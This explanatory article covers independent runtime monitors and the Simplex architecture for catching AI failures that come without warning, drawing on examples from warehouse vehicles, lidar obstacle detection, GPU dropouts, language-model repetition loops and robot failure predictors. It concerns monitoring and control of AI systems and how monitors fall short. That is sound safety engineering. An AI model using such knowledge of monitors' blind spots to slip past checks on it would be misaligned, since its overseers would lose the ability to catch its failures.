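# Independent runtime monitors for AI failures that give no advance warning

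## What is an independent runtime monitor?

An independent runtime monitor is a simple device or program that checks an AI system while it runs and detects failures once they have begun. The idea is older than AI. A circuit breaker, for example, cuts the current when it grows too large, whichever appliance is drawing it. Such monitors matter for AI because some AI systems fail abruptly, without any measurable warning.

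A neural network steers a vehicle that carries goods through a warehouse, using camera images to identify which parts of the floor are free. After months of working well, it mistakes a pallet in glossy wrapping for free floor, and the vehicle keeps its speed. No error message appears, because the software still received an image and produced a map of the floor on time. However, the vehicle also has a laser scanner low on its front, with its own connection to the brakes. The scanner measures the distance to objects by timing how long its light pulses take to return, and a fixed rule brakes the vehicle if anything is inside a set zone ahead. The pallet is inside that zone, so the vehicle stops in front of it.

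The vehicle in the example is imaginary, but its equipment is common. *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle*, a guide from the scanner maker SICK, describes how laser scanners slow or stop a vehicle when a person or an unexpected obstacle enters the zone they monitor. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024) lists a robot that carries two of these scanners as well as depth cameras. According to MHL News' *Make*, an article on obstacle detection for driverless warehouse vehicles, even several flat scanners together can miss things, and some obstacles overhang the vehicle's path. The pallet in the example is low and solid, so it crosses the plane of the laser.

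Vehicles on public roads have made mistakes similar to the network's. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed the four fatal collisions of vehicles under autonomous control for which they could find public investigation reports. In three of them, the system did not detect an object in its path: a truck, a white semi-trailer, and a crash attenuator (the cushion in front of a highway barrier). They caution that the failure to detect the object did not necessarily cause the crash.

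In this example, the *primary system* is the AI system that does the task, made up of the network and the software that turns its map into steering. The network is a *learned component*, meaning its developers fitted its behaviour to example images instead of writing explicit rules. The *onset* is the moment the failure begins, here the first image in which the pallet is in view and the network marks it as floor. It comes well before any collision. A *precursor* would be a measurable change before the onset that makes the failure more likely than usual, such as a slow decline in the network's accuracy on other pallets that day.

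An alarm before a failure begins is an *early warning*, and one that comes while the failure is under way is a *detection*. The scanner's alarm is a detection, because the network has already been wrong for a while when the pallet enters the scanner's zone. This is still early enough to prevent the harm, because the harm comes later than the failure. How far ahead the zone must reach depends on the vehicle's speed and brakes. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* for language models, whose failures often begin at a particular token (a word or piece of a word). They count an alarm as a warning only if it comes before that token. On Mistral, one of their three models, the median first alarm came after it.

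The scanner also has *separate sensing*, meaning that the primary system neither supplies nor processes the scanner's data. A second program that checked the same camera images as the primary system would not have separate sensing. *Authority* is what a monitor may do unaided, which can be to record, alert, block, limit, take over or stop. The scanner's authority is to stop the vehicle. A *safe state* is a condition that the system can be put and left in without harm. For the warehouse vehicle, that means standing still with the brakes on.

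### Silent failures and failures without warning

A failure is silent if the primary system reports no error while it is failing, and it comes without warning if there is no sign of it before it starts. These two properties are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other.

Suppose dust settles on the camera lens over several weeks. The network recognises pallets at eight metres, then six, then four, until one day it recognises a pallet too late. The failure is silent because the software never reports an error, but there was advance warning, since anyone who plotted the recognition distance would have seen it fall.

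Now suppose that an intact power connector snaps without warning, and the computer running the neural network loses power while the vehicle is in the middle of an aisle. The steering commands stop, so the vehicle's other electronics can report the fault at once. Even a crude check catches a failure this abrupt and obvious. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for a laboratory machine, in which a small program checks every two milliseconds whether the neural network has delivered a new output.

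The pallet in glossy wrapping is both, because the network's output arrives on time and in the right format, and nothing beforehand signals the failure. The network's confidence score cannot be relied on to reveal it either. Nesti and colleagues point out that malicious changes to an input, too small for a person to notice, can make a network produce a wrong output with a very high confidence score.

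A warning can be missing for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Sometimes no precursor exists. If the network computes each map from the current image alone, nothing in it changes before the pallet comes into view, so an extra instrument would have nothing to measure.

In other cases a precursor exists but the sensors or the sampling rate miss it. The network's map might flicker between "pallet" and "floor" for a twentieth of a second, while the vehicle's log stores only one map per second. The laser sensor on a rover that Nesti and colleagues tested delivers data about ten times a second, so a change that lasts less than a tenth of a second may not appear in its data.

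Sometimes the system records a precursor but nobody uses it. The remaining crash in the survey by Bansal and colleagues comes close to this. The perception system detected a pedestrian, then changed its classification of them, which led it to ignore their presence, so the detection had no effect on the driving. The changing labels could be a precursor or the failure itself, depending on when one considers the failure to have begun.

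An engineer who reads the logs after a failure cannot easily tell whether there was no precursor or the instruments missed it, because the logs show no change before the failure in either case. A finding of "no precursor" therefore applies only to the sensors and sampling rate used, and a better instrument may detect one.

### The Simplex architecture

Detecting the pallet helps only if it triggers a response. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches from a capable but unverified controller to a simple verified one.

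In every control cycle, the capable controller proposes a command, which in the warehouse is the network's choice of direction and speed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to such designs, allows the capable controller to be a human pilot, a neural network or complex conventional software. The monitor then checks the state of the machine, and in some versions the proposed command too, against a boundary that engineers set in advance. If the check passes, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise, a switch disconnects the capable controller and connects the fallback.

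The fallback is as simple as the task allows. The warehouse vehicle brakes to a standstill. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so Auto GCAS, a system that keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. Many versions can also return control after the fallback. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a switching module that hands control to the safe controller and returns it when the system is safe and stable again.

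The main difficulty is deciding where to put the boundary. It must come before the point of harm, because a loaded vehicle moving at full speed a few inches from the pallet will hit it however hard it brakes. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) states the rule using two sets of states. Admissible states satisfy every safety limit. Recoverable states are the admissible states from which the fallback can keep the machine within the recoverable set from then on. The vehicle's state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it isn't recoverable because the fallback can't prevent the collision.

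The monitor has to switch while the state is still recoverable. A common method shrinks the recoverable set by a margin equal to the fastest rate at which the state can change multiplied by the time between checks. If the gap to the pallet can close at no more than 2 metres per second and the monitor checks ten times a second, the margin is 0.2 metres, in addition to the braking distance.

Nesti and colleagues applied a rule of this kind to an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor must keep upright by swinging the arm beneath it. The state x consists of the angles of the pole and arm and the speeds at which those angles change. They used a model of the pendulum under the fallback controller to compute a matrix P such that the fallback can restore balance from any state in which xᵀPx is less than 1. The value of xᵀPx serves as an index of instability, which is 0 at perfect balance and near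 1 when the pole is close to the limit. When the index passes 1, the fallback takes over from the neural network. The network regains control only when the index drops below 0.1, and the wide gap between the two thresholds keeps the controllers from alternating rapidly.

A single bad command could in principle push the pole past the point of recovery between two checks. To strictly guarantee against this, the monitor would have to test the predicted next state instead of the present one. Nesti and colleagues left the prediction out because computing limits were tight, their boundary was cautious, and the case never arose in their experiments. Those reasons are adequate for a pendulum on a bench, but leaving the prediction out of a monitor for a vehicle near people would need stronger justification.

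The switching rule accepts or rejects a command without testing whether it is right. Sha (2008) explains why in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, using the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a guard lets it only rearrange the items, never add, delete or alter them, and then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. This arrangement is correct whatever does the fast sorting, even a person. Control is harder because often no one can check whether a steering command is the correct one. The monitor can instead check whether the machine would remain within its stability margin after the command. It rejects the command if the machine might not, and otherwise accepts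 it without knowing whether it is correct.

### Where the design came from

The usual reference for Simplex is Lui Sha's 2001 article in *IEEE Software*, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) had already described the design under the name Simplex.

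Sha and colleagues wanted to make software upgrades safer. They describe a factory whose manager refused a proven improvement because the last change to the control code had halted the whole process. The standard protection at the time was to run identical copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority, which made the upgrade problem worse. A new version on a minority of the computers has no effect, however good it is, and a new version with a bug on the majority brings the system down. Sha and colleagues proposed combining different programs that need only meet the same requirements, with the new program running the plant and a trusted one on standby.

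They also sorted the states of a plant into operational states, mishap states (those with damage or injury) and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from the operational states to a mishap, such as the distance to the edge of a cliff. To demonstrate the design, they let audiences insert arbitrary bugs into the program that balanced a pendulum, and reported that such changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Audiences could only try the bugs they thought of, so the design supports this claim more than the demonstration does.

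Sha singles out the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. When the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

The untrusted part does not have to be a learned component, and in the examples so far it was new code or a human operator. Replacing it with a neural network changes the design very little. The rover of Nesti and colleagues is similar to the warehouse vehicle, but a neural network steers it along a corridor while the monitor uses only laser distances. As obstacles get nearer, the monitor limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. *Assuring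 Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer under vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the proposal.

Simplex does not specify which sensors the monitor should use. The rover's monitor does not use the camera, but it relies on laser distances that also go to the neural network, so a faulty laser could give both wrong distances. Its sensing is therefore not separate by the definition above. Bansal and colleagues found a related gap in earlier Simplex designs for cars, which handled faults in control and planning but not obstacles that the perception software missed entirely.

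An independent runtime monitor is defined more narrowly than a Simplex monitor in some respects and more broadly in others. It has its own sensors, such as the warehouse scanner's laser. It uses only rules that a person can read and check, such as a distance and a zone, and has no learned parts. Its authority is set before the system starts work. The warehouse scanner, for example, may stop the vehicle but not steer it around the pallet. A monitor does not need a second controller, and some monitors can only sound an alarm.

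## Which AI failures come without warning?

An independent monitor detects failures, so it matters most for those that have no usable precursor. To show that a failure has none, researchers have to establish when it began, fix the permitted rate of false alarms in advance, and check whether any alarm came before the onset. Few studies do all of this. Among those that come closest, results vary between systems and sometimes between instruments on the same system.

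### Gradual tipping and random shocks

Ecologists and climate scientists have a theory of why only some abrupt changes have precursors. In this theory, the system is like a ball in a hollow. If the hollow slowly flattens, the ball takes longer to roll back after each small push until it finally rolls away, so anyone timing its returns would see the change coming. If the hollow keeps its shape and a single hard kick sends the ball over the rim, the earlier return times are normal and give no warning.

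Wissel (1984) derived the lengthening return time in *A Universal Law of the Characteristic Return Time near Thresholds*. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) brought the idea to a wide audience in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, with examples from ecosystems, the climate and financial markets. The simplest model has one variable, x, the system's distance from its resting state. Random disturbances of strength σ push x away from zero, and the system recovers at a rate λ, so after time t a disturbance has shrunk to a fraction e^(−λt) of its original size. Readings of x taken Δt apart therefore have a correlation of e^(−λΔt), and the variance of x is σ²/(2λ).

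In a system that drifts towards a tipping point, λ falls towards zero and both statistics rise. If λ drops from 1 to 0.1 per second, the correlation between readings one second apart rises from 0.37 to 0.90, and the variance grows tenfold. If a random shock tips the system instead, λ can stay the same until the shock arrives, in which case neither statistic changes beforehand. *Tipping Points in Open Systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2012) sets out this distinction. *Tipping Points: Early Warning and Wishful Thinking* (Ditlevsen and Johnsen, 2010) applies it to the abrupt warmings of the last ice age. It finds no sign of a gradual approach in an ice core and concludes that random fluctuations probably caused the warmings, which would make them hard to predict.

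The theory applies to AI only in part, because it requires a system whose state persists and recovers from disturbances. The warehouse network keeps no such state from one image to the next, so it has no recovery process that could slow down. A language model is a better candidate, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that the more often a sentence already appears in the text, the more likely a model is to repeat it. This feedback could push a model past a tipping point, but De Negri and colleagues did not measure recovery rates, so the theory remains only an analogy for language models.

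The sampling rate also affects which warning signs can be detected. Suppose a system's recovery time lengthens from one second to ten seconds. Readings taken ten minutes apart would be practically uncorrelated both before and after the change, so only the rise in variance could reveal it.

### GPUs that drop out

*When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) studies GPU servers at a computing centre in Göttingen, using readings taken ten minutes apart. GPUs are the processors on which most neural networks run. Some faults developed gradually, with a weak drift in temperature. In others, a GPU "fell off the bus", meaning the rest of the server could no longer reach it.

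The researchers selected seven of these dropouts from the operators' records, and five had complete measurements. In those five, the temperature, power and load readings contained little or no stable precursor. One dropout followed some activity in temperature and load, but the researchers found no pattern that held across the cases.

This looks like the random shock described in the theory, and a poor electrical connection could behave that way. But a thirty-second precursor would usually fall between two readings. Bidollahkhani and colleagues attribute the missing precursors partly to sparse sampling, so the data cannot distinguish a true shock from a drift that took less than ten minutes.

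They also measured the telemetry pipeline, the software that collects the readings, by recording how long each collection took, how many readings came back and which ones were missing. When a GPU dropped out, some or all of its readings disappeared and the total count fell. In one case in June 2025, this happened many hours before the routine health check recorded the fault. The clearest evidence of the failure here was the missing readings, which most monitoring software treats as poor data.

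The benefit in these cases was faster detection. The researchers used the fall in the number of readings to determine when each dropout occurred, so this signal could not come before the failure.

The researchers do report longer warning times for periods of unusual temperature drift, which they had defined from the GPU readings. When they let the top 1% of time windows raise an alert, adding the pipeline measurements increased one standard anomaly detector's average lead from 20 to 70 minutes and its median lead from zero to 15 minutes. A simpler detector had the same average lead with or without those measurements. The comparison did not include the dropouts.

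The dropouts may have had a precursor on a longer timescale. One server had two dropouts in about a month, and another had three in ten months. If a first dropout makes a second more likely, it is a precursor in the sense used here, although no reading in the final hour would show it. Five dropouts on two servers are too few to estimate how much the risk rises.

### Language models that get stuck in a loop

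Repetition loops allow a stricter test because they begin at an identifiable token. De Negri and colleagues ran three language models of similar size, Apertus, Llama and Mistral, on 3,630 prompts in mathematics, programming, medicine and other subjects. Each model answered every prompt ten times. A response counted as a failure if it entered a repeating pattern and stayed in it until the limit of 4,096 tokens. The onset of the failure was the first token of the first loop.

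Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, marked these onsets. Human reviewers then checked every test response that reached the limit and that Claude could judge. They confirmed 97 to 99% of the loops, depending on which model produced them, and moved any onset they disagreed with.

The PREWARN procedure first runs a monitor on a separate set of responses and chooses the lowest alarm threshold at which no more than 5% of the healthy responses set off an alarm. It then keeps that threshold fixed for the test and compares the first alarm in each looping response with the onset.

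The main monitors were probes. A probe takes the activations at one layer of the model (the numbers that the layer passes on), multiplies them by learned weights, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probes to give a high score starting 256 tokens before the onset, so that they would fire before the repetition was visible. For comparison, the researchers tuned six rules with no learned weights. One checked only whether the response had reached the length limit, three measured repetition in the text, and two measured the model's confidence in its next token.

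They also calculated how often random alarms with the same 5% budget would come before the onset. Some would do so by luck, so a monitor has to beat that rate to show that it can warn.

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping responses in the test | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| Probe: first alarm before the onset | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Probe: median first alarm | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |
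| Best rule without learned weights: first alarm before the onset | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Random alarms: first alarm before the onset | 25% | 34% | 17% |

The percentages cover only responses in which the monitor raised an alarm. These are nearly all the loops for the probes and about a third of them for the random alarms.

The probes in the table read the unmodified model's activations. The researchers also trained probes that pass the text through a second, adapted copy of the layers. On Apertus, the best of these fired a median of 232 tokens before the loop's onset. On Mistral, even the adapted probes fired after the onset. Adaptation can make information already in the text easier to extract but cannot add any, so the researchers suggest that on Mistral the signal may be weak or absent until the loop begins.

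The six rules detected loops well but barely beat chance at warning of them. Each raised an alarm on at least 81% of the loops, and most did so on nearly all of them, but the median first alarm of every rule came at least 148 tokens after the onset. The alarms came late because the rules measure repetition in the text and the model's confidence. The text does not repeat until the loop has completed its first cycle, and confidence rises only once the model is copying the previous cycle. A monitor that has no learned parts and has access only to the text would therefore detect these loops but rarely warn of them.

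The probes may also be less reliable than their success suggests. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began at a point where a healthy response would already have ended, so a probe could do fairly well by responding to length. On programming and medical prompts from sources not used in the probes' training, the unadapted Llama probe warned before only 20% of the loops, and its median first alarm came after the loop had begun.

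In 1,000 answers from Apertus, about 32 would loop. At the 5% budget, the unadapted probe would warn of about 21 of these in advance, but it would also raise an alarm on about 54 healthy answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm it does to interrupt a healthy answer.

### Why a good classifier may give no warning

Researchers often judge failure detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Each run has a single score, usually the highest score of any token in it, so AUROC doesn't depend on where that token appears.

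The length-based rule gives a score of 1 to the last token of a response that reaches the length limit and 0 to every other token. Every looping response reaches the limit and very few healthy ones do, so the rule has an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models. On Llama and Mistral, no other monitor in the comparison scored higher. Yet the rule fires only when the loop has used up all the remaining tokens, a median of roughly 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the loop began.

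Even random alarms reach an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90, because failed responses are longer than most healthy ones and so have more chances of drawing a high random number.

De Negri and colleagues confirmed the problem in two other ways. They deleted all but the highest score in each response, which removed almost all the early warnings but left AUROC unchanged. They also ranked 27 probes by AUROC and by how much of the 256 tokens before the onset each probe flagged, and the two rankings agreed only weakly (rank correlation 0.33).

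In a similar case from medicine, a commercial model for predicting sepsis had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions. This fell to 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 for those made before doctors had begun to test or treat for it. The model may have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

### Sudden failures with an early difference

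SWE-agent is a program that lets a language model repair software faults by searching files, editing them and running tests. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,000 recorded SWE-agent runs. It classed 97% of the failures it examined as sudden, but also found that failed and successful runs first diverged after only 8.7% of their length. These results come from different measurements, so they need not conflict.

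The researchers labeled each step of a run as one of 24 activities, such as a search or an edit. They used the recorded runs to map which activities can follow which. They then calculated each run's replay fitness, the share of its steps that the map allowed. They classed a failure as sudden if replay fitness did not decline gradually during the run. By this definition, 1,292 of the 1,329 failures were sudden.

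However, replay fitness averages 0.999 on SWE-agent and separates failed from successful runs no better than chance. An agent that edits the wrong file a dozen times makes only permitted moves, so its fitness stays at 1. The 97% figure therefore shows that replay fitness doesn't change gradually before failures, but some other measure might.

At the 8.7% point, the mix of activities across all the failed runs begins to differ from the mix across all the successful ones. A difference between groups can be real and still be of little use for judging a single run. Cho and colleagues also trained classifiers, which reached an AUROC of 0.66 with the first 10% of each run and 0.77 with the whole run.

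The records show whether each run succeeded, but not when a failure began. An early difference between successful and failed runs might therefore be a precursor to the failure, the beginning of the failure itself, or a sign that the task was hard from the start.

Cho and colleagues then simulated a monitor with simple threshold rules. It relies mainly on the cycle rate, a measure of how much a run returns to the same activities. The monitor caught 95.5% of the failures and fired on average 32% of the way through a run. Of the runs it flagged, 85.9% failed.

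These figures are less impressive than they look because 84.3% of the runs failed. The three percentages imply that the monitor also flagged about 84% of the successful runs. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that flagging every run would have scored slightly better on F1, a standard measure that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

Stricter thresholds on the cycle rate alone make monitors more selective. The third column in this table is calculated the same way from the published figures.

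| Cycle rate above | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Average point of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 85.2% | about 72% | 39% of the run |
| 0.842 | 65.3% | about 37% | 47% of the run |
| 0.917 | 38.9% | about 10% | 63% of the run |
| 0.957 | 11.3% | 0% | 59% of the run |

The strictest setting raised no false alarms, but the test contained only about 63 successful runs, so the true rate could still be almost 5%.

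The researchers sorted the agent's failures into two groups, which help explain the limits of the cycle rate. In 44% of failures, the agent was stuck in a cycle of edits, and the average cycle rate was 0.92. In the other 56%, the agent almost always submitted a wrong repair in the normal way, after a much shorter run. The sequence of activities in these runs can look much like that of a run with a correct repair. Their average cycle rate was 0.76, so a strict threshold will miss most of them.

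### Learned failure predictors for robots

Physical tasks leave more time for warning. A robot that grips a cup slightly off-centre may take several seconds to drop it, and a camera can record the poor grip in the meantime. Learned predictors use such signs to raise alarms well before the end of many failed runs.

In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained such a predictor on recorded successes and failures of robots. One part estimates the risk of failure from the current camera image. The other uses the robot's next movement to predict a compressed description of the resulting scene, then estimates the risk from that description. The monitor raises an alarm if either estimate passes a threshold that the researchers set using successful runs.

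They tested it with two learned robot controllers, OpenVLA and π0, on LIBERO-10, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. On average, the first alarm came 33% of the way through a failed run with OpenVLA and 40% with π0. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run.

The main results combine false alarms with other errors, but the false-alarm rate, F, can be calculated from two of the published scores. One is D, the average alarm time as a fraction of the run. The other is the main score, B, which is the average of 1 − D and 1 − F, so F = 2 − D − 2B. For OpenVLA, D is 0.326 and B is 0.701, so the monitor raised a false alarm on about 27% of successful runs. For π0, the rate was about 4.5%. A similar calculation shows that the monitor caught about 81% of failures with OpenVLA and 78% with π0. All these figures are averages over five threshold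 settings.

The π0 result is good evidence against the view that robots' failures are generally unpredictable. Alarm times mean little on their own, however. Diff-DAgger, an older method, raised the earliest alarms on π0, on average 16% of the way through a failed run, but the same formula implies that it also raised alarms on about 93% of the successful runs.

These numbers don't show how many alarms came before the robot's first error, because Liu and colleagues did not mark when errors began. In training, they assigned every failed run a risk that rose steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, wherever the mistake occurred. An alarm 40% of the way through might come before the first error or well after it. The part that assesses a movement in advance could in principle warn before the first error, if that movement is the error.

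Similar results exist for language models. De Negri and colleagues describe a 2026 detector for repetitive loops in models that reason step by step. It raised an alarm before the loop began in 64 to 76% of cases, typically more than a thousand tokens ahead. Its false-alarm rate was 24 to 34%, several times the limit in their own tests.

### No warning for which observer?

Only some instruments detect the warning signs of Llama's repetition loops. A probe can fire 137 tokens before a loop starts, while a reader of the text alone sees ordinary prose until the first repetition. On Mistral, the probes found little before the onset, but a different instrument might find more.

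Whether a failure comes without warning also depends on where one places its onset. De Negri and colleagues put it at the first token of the first loop, before any reader could recognise a repetition. If they had put it 150 tokens later, the median first alarm of the same unadapted probe on Mistral would have counted as a warning. The false-alarm budget matters just as much, because a monitor allowed to flag every run can always raise an alarm before the onset.

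A claim that a failure gives no warning is therefore testable only if it specifies the definition of onset, the permitted false alarm rate, the sensors, and the sampling rate.

Whether a failure gives an independent monitor any warning depends on what the monitor itself can measure. The warehouse scanner has no access to the network's activations. Even if a probe inside the network could flag the glossy pallet before the network mistook it for floor, the scanner's measurements would not change at that moment.

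## How can a monitor with no learned parts detect a failure?

A monitor can detect that an AI has failed by checking a condition that every acceptable behaviour satisfies, without doing the AI's task. The warehouse vehicle needs a neural network to choose among many acceptable routes, but none of those routes passes through a solid object. The scanner checks for solid objects without identifying them or planning a route.

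A violation of such a condition proves that something has gone wrong. As with the Simplex switching rule, the behaviour can still be wrong when the condition is met. For example, the vehicle could deliver its load to the wrong shelf without coming near an obstacle.

Engineers usually start from a hazard analysis, which lists the ways a system could cause harm, and turn each hazard into something a sensor can measure. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a factory robot that must not collide with a human. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. This rule is stricter than the original objective because it treats a box like a person. Most practical rules are too strict in some way, which causes many of their false alarms.

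The condition can concern geometry, physical state, timing or the order of events, and one monitor can combine several of these.

### Geometric checks

A geometric check measures the distance to surfaces around the machine. A fixed zone like the warehouse scanner's works poorly for a car with a laser sensor on its roof, because many of the beams hit the road and the car constantly passes walls and parked vehicles. Perception Simplex, designed by Bansal and colleagues, instead separates obstacles from the ground and compares them with the neural network's list of objects. It brakes only if the car could hit an obstacle that the network missed.

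The researchers first reduced the task to make the check simple. To avoid a collision, a car needs only the distance to each obstacle and the line on the road that it can't cross without hitting the obstacle. It doesn't matter whether the obstacle is a car, a wall or a person, because whether a route is free of collisions depends only on the total area that obstacles occupy. If an obstacle seems closer than it is, the car brakes unnecessarily, but if it seems farther away, the car may crash. The researchers therefore set a strict limit only on overestimates of distance.

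The sensor is a rotating lidar, a vertical stack of lasers that measures distance in every direction. In each direction it returns a column of points, one per laser. An existing algorithm called Depth Clustering works up each column from the lowest point, which it treats as ground, and calculates the slope from each point to the next. The slope is close to 0° on a flat road and 90° on the upright back of a truck. Where the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm marks that point and every point above it in the column as part of an obstacle. It then groups neighbouring obstacle points into clusters and draws a box around each cluster.

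This procedure is simple enough to analyse by hand. Suppose two neighbouring beams hit the upright face of an obstacle, so the line between the two hits has a slope of 90°. If the line from the last ground point to the lower hit has a slope of 30°, the slope changes first by 30° and then by 60°. Whatever the first slope is, the two changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, far above the threshold. Two hits on an upright surface therefore guarantee detection. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) uses the same two-hit rule for an air taxi.

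The height an obstacle needs to receive two hits depends on its distance. If a lidar is 2.2 metres above the road and has a beam at every half degree, the two lowest beams to reach an obstacle 20 metres away hit it 0.10 and 0.27 metres above the road, so the obstacle must be at least 0.27 metres tall to receive two hits. At 40 metres the beams are farther apart, and the required height is 0.45 metres.

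The exact minimum height varies unevenly with distance as different beams come into play. Bansal and colleagues replace it with a straight line that never falls below it. An obstacle of height y at distance x is then certain to be detected when

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, first derived this condition. The straight line is cautious. For the lidar in the group's road data, the exact minimum height stayed below 0.5 metres out to the sensor's full range of 75 metres.

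The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The laser pulses must return to the sensor. Dust, smoke, fog and rain can prevent this, as can surfaces that are extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent. As a rule of thumb, the researchers estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.
- The obstacle must be wide enough that it can't fit between neighbouring beams. At 75 metres this means about 17 centimetres.
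- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. This excludes anything within 6.7 metres of the main lidar, although extra sensors lower on the car can cover that area.

The first assumption also matters for the pallet in glossy wrapping, because shiny enough wrapping could deflect the scanner's pulses as well as confuse the camera. The proof covers only the separation of obstacles from the ground, not the later steps that group the points and filter out noise. A faulty filter could still remove a real obstacle.

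Whenever either list of objects changes, the monitor runs a short loop that compares its own list with the neural network's. For each obstacle it has found, the monitor checks whether an object in the network's list covers it. If none does, it calculates whether the car and the obstacle could collide before the car can stop, and brakes if they could. The monitor never brakes for an obstacle that is in the network's list, whatever the driving software plans to do about it.

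The detectability condition also limits the car's speed, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. A car at speed v with a delay L and a deceleration a needs a distance of vL + v²/(2a) to stop. For an obstacle 0.75 metres tall, a delay of 0.01 seconds and a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², the researchers calculated a limit of 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 km/h. The formula gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres at that speed, so detection was guaranteed only within about 21 metres, although the lidar's range in clear air was 100 metres.

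### Tests of Perception Simplex

Bansal and colleagues tested the obstacle detector on lidar recordings from the self-driving car company Waymo. They randomly selected 16 clear-weather scenes, which contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, counting an object once for each frame in which it appeared. Of these, 7,565 were far enough away for the method to apply and posed a risk of collision.

An automatic comparison with the labels confirmed that the detector had found 7,402 of the 7,565. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. In 153 cases, they judged that the label was larger than the real object or out of position. In the other 10, the detector had split one vehicle into several boxes. They concluded that the detector had not missed any obstacle.

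This is good evidence that the detector works in clear weather, but weaker than 7,565 separate successes would be, because many labels belong to the same vehicles in successive frames. The test also counted only misses, not false alarms.

The researchers then tested the complete design in simulation. A car controlled by Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, approached a stationary vehicle in its lane. They combined eight starting speeds, from 5 to 40 metres per second, with ten starting distances, from 10 to 100 metres. They ran each combination ten times in each of three configurations, for 2,400 runs in total. In the first configuration, Apollo drove without the monitor. In the second, the car braked from the first moment, the best response any monitor could achieve. In the third, the researchers removed the stationary vehicle from the object list that Apollo sent to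 the monitor, as if the neural network had missed it.

At starting speeds below the limit of 17.71 metres per second, the monitor did as well as immediate braking. Neither could prevent every collision, because a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 15 metres to stop at that deceleration and will hit an obstacle 10 metres ahead. Above that limit, cars using the monitor had more collisions than cars that braked immediately. Some still stopped in time, partly because false detections had made them brake early.

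The simulation shows how the monitor responds when the network misses an obstacle, but not how often networks miss obstacles, because the researchers introduced every fault themselves. The speed limit also assumes a delay of 10 milliseconds, whereas the longest times they measured for the monitor's two steps add up to 48 milliseconds. Using 48 milliseconds lowers the limit only slightly, to about 17.4 metres per second.

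A more important restriction is that the guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. A pedestrian who steps into the road may get closer faster than the calculation allows. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) keeps this restriction in a later version of the design and also assumes that no sensor fails.

### Limits on physical state

Other monitors check quantities such as speed, tilt or separation against a limit. Engineers write the limit as a function h of the machine's state s, where h(s) is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, for example, two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, so h is their separation in metres minus 30.

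Like a Simplex monitor, this kind of monitor has to act before the machine crosses the limit. A barrier condition achieves this by restricting how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. When h is large, it may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of fall approaches zero as h does. Even if h always falls as fast as permitted, it shrinks exponentially, as h(0)e^(−αt), and never reaches zero, so the machine cannot cross the boundary.

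For example, suppose a trolley rolling straight towards a wall must stay at least 0.5 metres from it, and that for now we assume it can change speed instantly. If d is the distance to the wall, then h = d − 0.5. Since h falls at the trolley's speed v, the barrier condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). With α set to 1 per second, the trolley may travel at up to 2 metres per second when 2.5 metres from the wall, but only 0.1 metres per second when 0.6 metres away. If the controller requests a higher speed, the monitor reduces it to the limit.

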